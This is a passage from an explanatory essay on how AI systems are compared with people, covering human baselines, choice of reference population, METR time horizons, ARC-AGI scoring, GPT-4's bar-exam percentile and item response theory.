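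The article is mostly about another of the four, which users of the forum Hacker News alleged was written by an AI. The accusation matters less for construct validity than the article suggests, because an AI could write a test that measures learning well, and careful writing by a person doesn't guarantee one. But if the judges did overlook careless work, winning a prize is poor evidence that a test is sound.

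Uncertainty is difficult to measure because a model's stated confidence may have little to do with how it acts. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon considers letting the model bet instead. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $4, and the model may decline to answer. Answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 80%, so a model's choice to answer implies that it is at least 80% confident. This holds only if the model tries to maximise its average winnings. A cautious model that is 85% sure might decline anyway, and its score would then partly reflect its attitude to risk.

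zxsimon and a partner won a prize for executive functions with Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. In one type, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and the player may have to abandon the original plan. In one game Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a mistake, then concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

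In the other type, the player has three creatures and must find out by trial which creature beats which opponent. The rules may reverse partway through. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn, then spent about ten turns rechecking the alternatives. The rules had reversed by the time it committed, and it did not explore again. zxsimon reads this as a lack of working memory and flexibility.

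The farm games isolate their target well in one respect, because the software awards a win as soon as the model switches to the right plan, so later mistakes don't affect the score. zxsimon did this to save money, after finding that models that switched correctly almost always went on to win. But some models failed because they reasoned badly at the start and never had a workable plan to change, and their losses still count as failures of executive functions. The testers could first ask each model how long a farm takes to pay off, and analyse separately the games of models that answer incorrectly.

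zxsimon is also unsure whether the models were doing their best, and concedes that Turn Bench neither resembles real work closely nor shows that its results hold up under different prompts.

Another entry for executive functions, which Lothian, in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, describes, tests planning. The model has to assign employees to shifts while respecting a set of constraints. Ordinary optimisation software can calculate the best schedule, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 by comparison with it. The problems range from 105 slots to 3,360. These are the four models at the top of the ranking:

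| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

Lothian varies the size of the problem but not its type, as a targeted test should. However, GPT-5.4 is about 32 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on medium problems and 16 behind on large ones, which is odd if both sizes measure the same ability. A larger schedule also requires a longer answer, with more chances to lose track of a constraint or skip a slot, which may explain the reversal. That would partly be a difference in volume, in ADeLe's terms. If the model could run code, it might call the same optimisation software and get a perfect score, much as a system with a search engine can pass a memory test.

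DeepMind's next Kaggle hackathon offers $50,000 over three weeks for tasks that leading models still fail, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The hackathon will not necessarily fill the gaps, because such a task can be useful without isolating any faculty.

The new tests also have very little human data. Lothian compares models with the best possible schedule, and nocode.tech reports no human scores for GAUGE. zxsimon had five people try the battle games, and all five found them quite trivial. This suggests that the rules are clear and that impossible games don't explain the models' failures, but five people are far too few to estimate what percentage of adults a model outperforms.

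## How is a human baseline collected, and what can go wrong?

A human baseline is an estimate of how a large group of people would do on a test, based on the scores of a much smaller sample. Collecting one takes more work than showing that a test is playable, which took only five people for zxsimon's battle games. Testers choose the group, recruit a sample from it, give the sample the test under the same conditions as the system, discard responses that are not genuine attempts, and report the scores with their uncertainty. A mistake at any step can make the system look better or worse relative to people, even if its own score is correct.

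Such mistakes seem to be common. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines for foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots), using a checklist of recommendations drawn from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure reliably how much people and models differ. The paper's plain-language summary describes most of the comparisons as not very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people or gave people and models tasks that were effectively different.

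### Finding the people

Testers first have to decide whose performance they want to estimate, which is itself difficult, and then find people who resemble that group. Suppose half of all adults would score 60% on a puzzle test and the other half, who enjoy puzzles, would score 80%, so the true average is 70%. If puzzle lovers make up four fifths of the volunteers, the sample will average about 76%, and a system that scores 73% will look worse than the average adult when it is better.

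A baseline can also come from too few people. Chollet and colleagues report that two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. This shows that some people can solve nearly all of the tasks, but it is very weak evidence of what people in general would score.

*RAIL* (2026), a benchmark of auditory abilities, recruited 24 adults with normal hearing. If people's scores on such a test have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of 24 people has a standard error of 15/√24, or about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either side of the average, so a system that scores 4 points above the sample's average might not be better than the average adult.

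The full benchmark has about 6,000 items, too many for most people to answer, so the researchers drew 20 items at random for each of 32 abilities and recalculated the models' scores on the same 640 items. If they had compared people's scores on the 640 with models' scores on all 6,000, people could have scored higher just because the draw happened to include easier items.

### Matching the conditions

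The easiest condition to match under DeepMind's protocol is the instructions, including any worked examples. In *GAIN* (2026), participants read a scenario and decide whether to comply with a norm, deviate from it or escalate the matter. The researchers gave people and models the same instructions, but people answered by clicking a button, while models had to produce structured text. A model could therefore choose the right option and still lose a point for a formatting error that a person had no chance to make.

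The formats differed more in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), where fifty people played a graphical game and the models played a text version under the same instructions. Giving people the text version would have matched the formats, but it might have handicapped them, because most people find it easier to look at a game than to read it. Testers with the resources could give each version to half of the sample and report how much the format matters.

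The number of attempts allowed also affects the human score. Suppose people solve 60% of a set of puzzles on the first attempt, and each further attempt solves a third of those that remain. They will score 60% with one attempt, 73% with two and 82% with three. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* reports that people in the benchmark's human baseline had two attempts at each task, to match the rules for AI systems.

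People also get tired during a long test, unlike an AI system. The test in *AwarenessBench* (2026) takes people up to five hours, and the instruction sheet recommends a break every 60 to 90 minutes. If everyone takes the memory test at the end of a long session, their scores will understate how good their memory is. Testers can prevent this by varying the order of the items from person to person, as the *RAIL* researchers did.

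Tools are probably the hardest condition to match. Psychologists usually restrict them so that a test draws on the mental process they want to study, but DeepMind's protocol tests a system together with its tools. Burnell and colleagues conclude that participants should at least have the tools that testers expect the system to use. Otherwise, testers might compare a system that has a calculator with people doing long division in their heads.

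Giving participants the same tools as the system may not help them as much as it helps the system. If the system can run Python code, testers could give every participant a computer with Python installed, but most adults can't program, so their scores would hardly change. The system's percentile on a reasoning test would then partly reflect its programming skill. If testers can switch off the system's tools, they could also run a second comparison in which neither the system nor the participants have any.

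The rule also needs an exception for AI. If participants could consult the system under test or a similar one, the testers would be measuring people with AI assistance. The instruction sheet for *AwarenessBench* allows pen and paper, calculators, and dictionary or translation software for academic terms, but forbids search engines, chatbots and any other outside help. The ban on search engines is fair only if the models also work without search engines.

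### Getting people to try

A test score is a poor measure of ability if the test-taker, human or AI, isn't trying. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that ARC Prize paid participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. The bonus gives people a reason to try, but combined with the time limit, it also gives them a reason to skip hard tasks.

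The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, and 62% of attempts succeeded. At $5 per solved puzzle, a typical participant could expect to earn about $1.35 in bonuses per minute (0.62 × $5/2.3). Spending five more minutes on a hard puzzle would mean giving up about $6.70 in expected bonuses from other puzzles for a chance at $5. The researchers counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a puzzle that someone looked at and abandoned counted as a failure. The same people might have scored higher with a set number of puzzles and no time limit.

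Some participants click through without reading. *GAIN* caught inattentive workers by mixing in dummy scenarios that told them which action to select. Suppose 10 people out of 100 guess among four options and score 25%, while the others average 80%. The sample averages 74.5%, and removing the guessers corrects it to 80%.

But if those 10 people were trying and found the test hard, removing them would overstate what people can do. Testers should therefore not exclude participants for low scores on the test itself. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), researchers used very simple extra tasks to decide whom to exclude, and left those tasks out of the results. This is better, but it may still remove some people who belong to the population and would have done badly on the test.

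Dropouts cause a similar problem. If 100 people start a test and the 70 who finish average 80%, the average for all 100 could be anywhere from 56%, if the other 30 would have got everything wrong, to 86%, if they would have got everything right. People who are doing badly may be more likely to leave, so 80% is probably too high.

### Participants who use AI

Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) can paste the questions into a chatbot. If people average 50% on a test, a chatbot scores 90%, and four fifths of the workers use it for every question, the "human" average will be 82%. A system that scores 75% will then appear worse than the average person, when it is 25 points better. The error can also go the other way. Leading models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC Prize published its paper on the test in May 2025, so a participant who relied on one would have lowered the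 human score.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried to measure how often online survey participants use language models. In July and August 2025 they surveyed 250 people on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk and recorded their keystrokes, pasting and tab switching. The share who appeared to use a language model ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval ratings above 98% on their platform, so selecting workers by rating would not have solved the problem.

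The survey asked for opinions about drones and privacy, and Xu and Malkin counted a person as using AI if AI helped with at least one written answer. They could not confirm their suspicions or tell someone who polished a sentence from someone who had the model write everything. The rates might be quite different on a test with right answers. Cheating could also be harder to detect on a multiple-choice test, because the worker has no text to paste back.

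Attempts to stop participants from using AI had mixed results. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom the researchers asked to avoid AI appeared to use it, but so few of those who weren't asked had used it that the difference could easily be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was followed by lower-quality data. Attention checks don't help much, because a language model can follow an instruction to select a particular option at least as well as a person can.

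Testing people in person makes it much easier to stop them from using AI. ARC Prize tested its participants in a conference room, at most 34 at a time. However, in-person testing limits the sample to people who live nearby and have a few hours to spare, so testers may have to choose between a representative sample and one they can supervise.

### What developers disclose

Readers can judge a baseline only if they know how the testers collected it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and set out what AI developers should disclose about tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A developer who compares a model with people should:

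- describe the sample and how the testers recruited it
- give statistics on people's performance
- explain any differences between the people's test and the model's
- describe how the testers elicited people's performance.

Under STREAM, a developer without a human baseline should explain why one was not appropriate or feasible, and offer another point of comparison. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by fully describing a poor baseline.

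*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies this standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and seven were not even partially met by any report.

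DeepMind's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. DeepMind's scores were accurate as far as anyone knows, but readers could not tell from them that Gemini performed at about expert level.

Reed and colleagues also point out a mismatch in their own comparison. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the experts had to find all the correct answers to each question, while Gemini had the easier task of picking a single correct one. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one answer, but 44% and 35% respectively when they had to find them all (on a slightly different set of questions). The mismatch could therefore give a model an advantage of 15 points or more over the experts.

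### One study, several human scores

Even when a study is well documented, there may be no single human score. ARC Prize tested 407 people on candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2, and they made 13,405 attempts. Depending on how one counts, people score anywhere from 60% to 100%:

| Human score | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 60% | The average human score that Epoch AI gives |
| 62% | Successful attempts on all candidate tasks, including those that ARC Prize later dropped |
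| 66% | Successful attempts pooled across all people, in the results after selection |
| 75% | Successful attempts when the results are aggregated by task |
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved, in two attempts or fewer |

"Humans solve 100%" and "the average person solves 60%" can both be true, because the 100% is for a group of people. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), about nine or ten people tried each task on average. Suppose ten people try a task and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody solves it is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹, or about 0.16%. The chance that at least two people solve it is therefore about 99.8%.

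On 120 such tasks, there is about an 82% chance that every task will have at least two solvers, but practically no chance that any particular person will solve all 120. Comparing a system's 70% with the human 100% therefore means comparing one test-taker with a panel of ten, only two of whom have to solve each task. Pooling raises machine scores too. In the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the best program solved 20% of the private tasks, while all the programs together solved 49%.

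The pooled score also depends on the size of the panel. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that for 98.8% of the tasks in the public ARC-AGI-1 training and evaluation sets, at least one of roughly ten online participants found the solution. That figure would probably rise with 1,000 people per task, as the paper notes, even though the average person would be no better at the tasks.

The 100% human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 is also partly a result of how the tasks were selected. ARC Prize discarded any candidate task that fewer than two people had solved, so the remaining tasks were bound to score 100%. A difficult task can pass this filter by luck: if only one person in five can solve it, there is still about a 62% chance that at least two out of ten people who attempt it will succeed. The filter was also slightly lenient on tasks with several test grids, because a person only had to solve one of the grids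 to count as a solver.

The filter shows that people without special training can solve the tasks, which is mainly what ARC Prize needed. One of the averages is more useful for estimating how a system compares with a typical person. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize later changed its human reference from the second-best player on each level to the median player, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

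Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between participants' scores and their occupation, technical experience or any other background they reported. This is some evidence that a different mix of professions would have produced similar results, but it doesn't show how people who would never volunteer for a puzzle study would have done.

### Measuring tasks in human time

A baseline can also record how long people take. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses people's times to measure how difficult tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On the paper's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

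They fit the same kind of S-shaped curve as Zhou and colleagues, but replace the rated demand with the logarithm of human time and the ability with the logarithm of the horizon. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a steepness of 1 (using natural logarithms), the predicted success rate is 80% on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks.

The human times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. If several people completed a task, the researchers took the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no measured time, so they estimated it.

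Only successful attempts count towards these times. On the short tasks, which take people up to 30 seconds, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, so excluding failures makes little difference. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 did. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in 2 hours, one finishes in 8, and two give up after 10. The recorded time is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours, even though the other two needed more than 10. The recorded time may therefore be too short, and a model that completes the task will get less credit than it should. But people also give up because they are bored or their computer crashes, and counting those attempts as evidence of difficulty would make the task look too long.

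Human baselines for long tasks take many hours to collect. Three successful attempts at each of 31 eight-hour tasks would take at least 744 hours, and failed attempts might well double that. This probably helps explain why METR has so few measured times for its longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the other 26 (METR, 2026).

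These estimates matter most for the newest systems, because only the long tasks can distinguish between systems that complete nearly all of the short ones. If the estimated times for long tasks were all twice the true times, a system with a true horizon of eight hours could appear to have a horizon of nearly 16 hours, while the measured horizon of a system that only manages ten-minute tasks would barely change.

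The reported margins of error are already wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, the upper end of METR's interval was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older suite. In the 2025 paper, the researchers calculated such intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' attempts. This method captures some of the effect of random errors in the human times, but misses any bias that all the estimates share.

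Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend over time than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the horizons together. That seems right for errors spread evenly along the scale, but errors concentrated in the long tasks would affect new models more than old ones and could make progress look faster or slower than it is.

There is also evidence that human time is a reasonable measure of difficulty for models. On the original suite, it accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate, although tasks that take people equally long can vary widely in difficulty for a model. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR considered letting a task's difficulty for models differ from its human time. METR was unsure of the effect but thought this change was relatively unlikely to move results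 outside the existing intervals.

Even a sound baseline supports comparison only with the people who were timed, on the tasks and under the conditions used. Kwa and colleagues tested how much the choice of people matters by timing two groups on a small set of METR's own software issues. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a fix that takes a maintainer 10 minutes could take a contractor between 50 minutes and three hours. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. METR's horizons could therefore help a manager choose between a model and a new contractor, but a manager who wanted to replace a maintainer would need a baseline of maintainers.

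## Which people should be the standard?

A system can do better than most people in one group and worse than most in another, so a percentile means little until the tester names the group. Even METR's contractors and maintainers, all professional programmers, set very different standards for the same software issues. The groups researchers have proposed for judging AGI differ far more, from specialists in one field to everyone alive.

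### Adults with a secondary education

Burnell and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want to sample widely because they are interested in the full range of human ability. They also want the results to indicate how a system will do in real situations, which often require knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only as adults and usually sharpen through formal education.

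The second reason is a good one for leaving out children, but weaker for adults who left school early. DeepMind's sample would exclude a carpenter who left school at 15 and has run a business for 30 years, even though she deals with real situations all the time.

The paper doesn't name a country, although a footnote equates the required level with a US high-school degree. The choice of country matters because it determines how many adults the rule excludes. In the US, 9% of people aged 25 and over had no high-school diploma in 2022, according to Census figures quoted in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024). A system that outperforms 50% of the adults who finished secondary school and 90% of those who didn't would outperform about 54% of all US adults, so the exclusion would lower its percentile by about 4 points. In a country where 60% of adults didn't finish, the same system would outperform 74%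 of all adults, and the exclusion would lower its percentile by 24 points.

Burnell and colleagues also concede that no practical sample is likely to capture everything people can do. A random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 0.1% chance of including someone with a one-in-a-million talent. So they call for further scrutiny even when a system reaches the 99th percentile on all ten faculties.

### A well-educated adult

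*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". The standard is an individual because the definition is meant to measure human-level AI, and requiring a system to know everything that all well-educated people know between them would be a superhuman requirement.

However, their well-educated adult is unusual. They explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested dimension, rather than someone with a college degree. Their example questions cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and other parts of the test require calculus and keeping a musical beat. Many educated people can do some of this, but few can do all of it. If half of them had mastered each of the ten domains,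 and mastery of each domain were independent of the others, only one in 1,024 would have mastered all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half.

The standard also excludes people for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. US history is one of the topics, for instance, so a well-educated adult in Jakarta would probably score lower on it than one in Boston.

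### People who have the skill

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with skilled adults, which helps people decide whether to rely on it. For example, a publisher who needs a novel translated from Finnish wants to know how the system compares with translators of Finnish. Comparing it with all adults would be almost useless, because a system that knew a few hundred words of Finnish would outperform over 99% of them.

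The tester still has to decide who counts as skilled. The median is lower if anyone who has taken a Finnish course qualifies than if only professional translators do. Morris and colleagues don't set a general rule. The choice doesn't matter at their top level, because a superhuman system has to outperform every human.

Experts are the strictest version of this standard. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts average about 70% and leading models had reached 85% to 88%. This comparison helps show whether a model could do some of a specialist's work. It is less informative about how the model compares with any one person, because a chemist is an expert on only some of the questions. Comparisons with skilled adults in general have the same limitation, since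 a system that matched the median translator, the median programmer and the median accountant would be more versatile than practically anyone alive.

### Should most people pass?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, argues that the average person should meet any definition of general intelligence. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that nearly all of them fail must be measuring something else. The post especially objects to the seemingly human-level requirement that an AGI be able to do anything that any human can do. That includes what Einstein could do, and even Einstein wasn't world-class at everything. The author also worries that people who keep raising the bar will fail to notice how fast AI is progressing.

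One commenter replies that a definition that includes most humans is the bad one, because most humans can't do the interesting things that humanity does. The commenter adds that people have read for years that AGI is extremely dangerous, and will misunderstand if the word now refers to a system with average abilities. The author answers that people had in mind the dangers of superintelligence, which already has its own name.

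The two sides disagree mainly about what the word should be used to warn people about, and no test can settle that. But another commenter proposes a standard that would change the tests. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play at a modest level, so the commenter suggests comparing a system with the median human after a month of training in the task. A system would then no longer get credit just because most people had never had a reason to learn something. The drawback is that training 1,000 people full-time for a month would take about 160,000 hours for a single skill.

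### One bar exam score, several percentiles

GPT-4's result on the bar exam, which American lawyers have to pass to practise, shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it said GPT-4 had passed a simulated exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The score was 298 out of 400, half of it from multiple-choice questions and half from essays.

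Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of GPT-4's percentile. OpenAI's technical report cited none, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Illinois had published percentile charts for its own, similar exam, and a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, this was the benchmark the original researchers cited.

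The February exam attracts many people who failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters tend to score lower, and on the Illinois charts the median was about 264 for a February exam and 282 for a July one. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's percentile in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
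| February candidates | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last row follows from the row above it. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. That leaves 31% who pass with a lower score than GPT-4, out of the 69% who pass, and 31/69 is 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives about 48%, which is the figure in his table for a score of 300.)

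These are estimates, because data on first-time candidates is limited. Martínez assumed scores follow a normal distribution and inferred its spread from New York's pass rate. For the essay figure in the last row, he removed everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, as if they had all failed the exam. He acknowledges that this is implausible, since some people make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers. Including those people would move GPT-4 somewhat above the 15th percentile.

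VnExpress reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez is quoted as saying that first-time candidates are the most accurate comparison, or those who pass if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. He seems right that the February group is a poor choice for either purpose. The 90% figure may be fair as a comparison with the people who sat the exam that February, but readers couldn't tell from the words "test takers" that so many of them had already failed once.

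Even the candidates who passed are an imperfect stand-in for good lawyers. As Martínez points out, they have little professional incentive to score much above the pass mark, so some may have stopped studying once they expected to pass.

Using DeepMind's reference population would change the result again. Burnell and colleagues list legal knowledge as part of memory, so a test of memory could include questions like these. Most adults with a secondary education have never studied law, and a score of 298 would probably put GPT-4 above nearly all of them. Its memory for law would then count as outstanding in a cognitive profile, even though the same score is slightly below average among newly qualified lawyers.

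### Estimating how everyone alive would do

Romero and colleagues want to use the whole world population as the reference. Their main reason is that results from different samples are hard to compare. If 60% of American students solve one problem and 60% of British pensioners solve another, the two problems may not be equally difficult. Estimating how many people in the world would solve each one would put both on the same scale.

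Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from five existing datasets and use only items that work as plain text:

| Dataset | People tested | Items used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | Pupils aged about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14, in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR | In the main sample, nearly 97,000 people with an average age of 26, about 75% of them in the US | 25 |
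| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, recruited at ages 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and the UK | 401 |

PISA and TIMSS are international school assessments, ICAR is a public collection of reasoning tests, and UK Biobank is a health study that included a two-minute reasoning test. ReliabilityBench was designed to compare how hard questions are for people and for language models.

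A language model then extrapolates from the people who took the test to the world's population. The prompt describes the test-takers and gives the item and their success rate. For example, one PISA item gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his steps, and asks for his walking speed. In the PISA sample, 19% of students got it right. The prompt asks what percentage of the world's population would succeed under similar exam conditions, and tells the model to account for differences in schooling, age and health, and for how much people forget after they leave school. The researchers used five language models and reworded the prompts in 27 ways to test whether the wording mattered.

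The method relies on the hypothesis that language models have learned a great deal about human populations. If they have, testers could estimate a human baseline for thousands of items without recruiting anyone.

The world population would have drawbacks as a standard even if the estimates were perfect. It includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this may make "human level" easier for AI to reach than if the standard were educated, healthy people. They add that very populous countries such as India and China could dominate the average, while small countries and minorities would barely affect it.

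### From success rates to levels

Romero and colleagues convert each estimated success rate, *p*, into a level of difficulty:

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

Each step up the scale divides the share of people who succeed by the base, *B*. With a base of 10, a task that everyone can do is at level 0, one that 1 in 10 people can do is at level 1, and one that 1 in 1,000 can do is at level 3.

The levels in ADeLe's rubrics were meant to work roughly like this, with a base of 10 for every demand. Romero and colleagues checked by plotting the rated level of the items against the difficulty calculated from the language models' estimates. The slope of the line gives the base. It came out at about 5.1 for knowledge and 32 for volume, the demand that reflects how long a task takes. The level of a task that one person in 1,000 can do therefore depends on the scale:

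| Scale | Base | Calculation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | log 1,000 / log 10 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | log 1,000 / log 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Volume | 32 | log 1,000 / log 32 | 2.0 |

The correction matters when comparing a system's abilities with one another. A system at level 3 for both knowledge and volume looks equally strong in both, even though, by this formula, about one person in 133 succeeds at level 3 for knowledge (5.1³) and only about one in 33,000 does for volume (32³).

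The results suggest that some of the other scales' rubrics don't track human difficulty well. The base for spatial reasoning is 1.26, so a task that one person in 1,000 can do would be at level 30, but the rubric's top level is "5 and above". Romero and colleagues suggest moving some levels down and finding harder items for the top. For social cognition, the slope was negative, so items with higher ratings appeared to be easier. They attribute this to a shortage of items at levels 3 and 4.

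The data also contain little direct evidence about very rare abilities. If one person in 1,000 can do a task, the expected number who can do it among the 189 people who took ReliabilityBench is about 0.2. Multiple-choice questions have a further limit because people can guess, so with four options the success rate will rarely fall far below 25%, which is only level 0.6 with a base of 10.

A level isn't a percentile, either. Suppose a test asks for the names of 1,000 village mayors, and one person in 1,000 knows each name, but a different person for each. With a base of 10, each question is at level 3. A system that names all 1,000 mayors has outperformed everyone, although "level 3" might suggest that one person in 1,000 could do as well.

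### Testing the estimates

Romero and colleagues tested the extrapolation on cases where they knew the answer. They gave a language model the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked it to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. A useful comparison is the subgroup's own rate, taken as the estimate without adjustment.

| Dataset | Mean error with a language model | Mean error without adjustment | Correlation with a language model | Correlation without adjustment |
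|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.068 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.129 | about 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.03 is 3 percentage points. On ICAR, the language models removed roughly half the error. On TIMSS, the best model was barely more accurate than making no adjustment, and three of the five were less accurate. Their correlations were also lower, so they were worse at predicting which items were harder. The PISA results were in between, with errors of 0.09 to 0.11.

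The test is also easier than the real task because the subgroup is part of the total. Women made up 66% of the main ICAR sample. If 60% of women and 50% of men solve an item, the rate for the whole sample is 56.6%, so using the women's rate as the estimate gives an error of only 3.4 percentage points. The ICAR participants are a tiny fraction of the world's population, so including them in the world total barely moves the world rate toward theirs.

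The language models' estimates for the world differ, and there is no world data to check them against. On ICAR, DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates for the world were on average 17 percentage points away from the participants' actual success rates, and Grok 3's were 34 points away. Some difference is expected because the ICAR sample isn't like the world, but the two sets of estimates can't both be right about its size.

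The logarithmic scale makes such disagreements look smaller. If one model estimates that 32% of people would solve an item and another estimates 16%, the levels differ by only 0.3 with a base of 10. The smaller differences help if the errors are random, but errors that grow with difficulty would also change the slope, and so the base.

Romero and colleagues reply that the weak results on TIMSS are not a hard limit, and that better models and training data may improve them. They also argue that the method gets worse with cultural distance from the models' training data, rather than failing at random. When they grouped countries by how well the method worked, the average correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster dominated by Western and English-speaking countries, and about 0.02 in a cluster that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia.

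The pattern may help researchers improve the method, but it casts doubt on estimates for the world population, most of which lives outside the West. Finland was also in the second cluster, so cultural distance may not fully explain the pattern. Romero and colleagues suggest that the models misjudged the order in which some countries teach their material. Even 0.59 is well below the 0.83 obtained without any adjustment.

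They also reply that the exact reference group matters less than it seems, because its purpose is to fix a unit. People originally defined the metre by the size of the Earth, and it would still have been a useful unit if they had measured the Earth slightly wrong. Once the scales exist, testers can place any group on them, including educated adults, and compare a system with that group.

This works for an error that affects every scale equally. If the estimates make all tasks look twice as rare as they are, the scores of a system and a group of nurses will shift by the same amount. But if the language models overestimate how much the world's population knows about chemistry and underestimate how well it reasons, the knowledge and reasoning scales will have different errors. Testers could still compare the system with the nurses on each scale, but they couldn't conclude that its knowledge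 was further above the human norm than its reasoning.

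## Do the same items measure the same ability in people and in machines?

Two test-takers can get the same score by solving different items. Suppose a memory test has ten easy items, each of which 90% of people solve, and ten hard ones, each of which 10% solve. A typical person solves nine easy items and one hard one, for a score of 50%. A system that solves one easy item and nine hard ones also scores 50%, so a cognitive profile would place it near the middle of the human distribution.

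If the testers had written ten more easy items, the typical person would score 19 out of 30 (63%) and the system 11 out of 30 (37%). With ten more hard items instead, the two scores would swap. The system's percentile therefore depends on how many items of each kind the testers happened to write. This matters less when comparing two people, because the one with the better memory usually does better on both kinds.

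### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, from the record of who got which items right. In the two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

- *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability. The zero point is arbitrary, and testers often put it at the average of the group.
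- *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which someone has a 50% chance of solving it.
- *a* is the item's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

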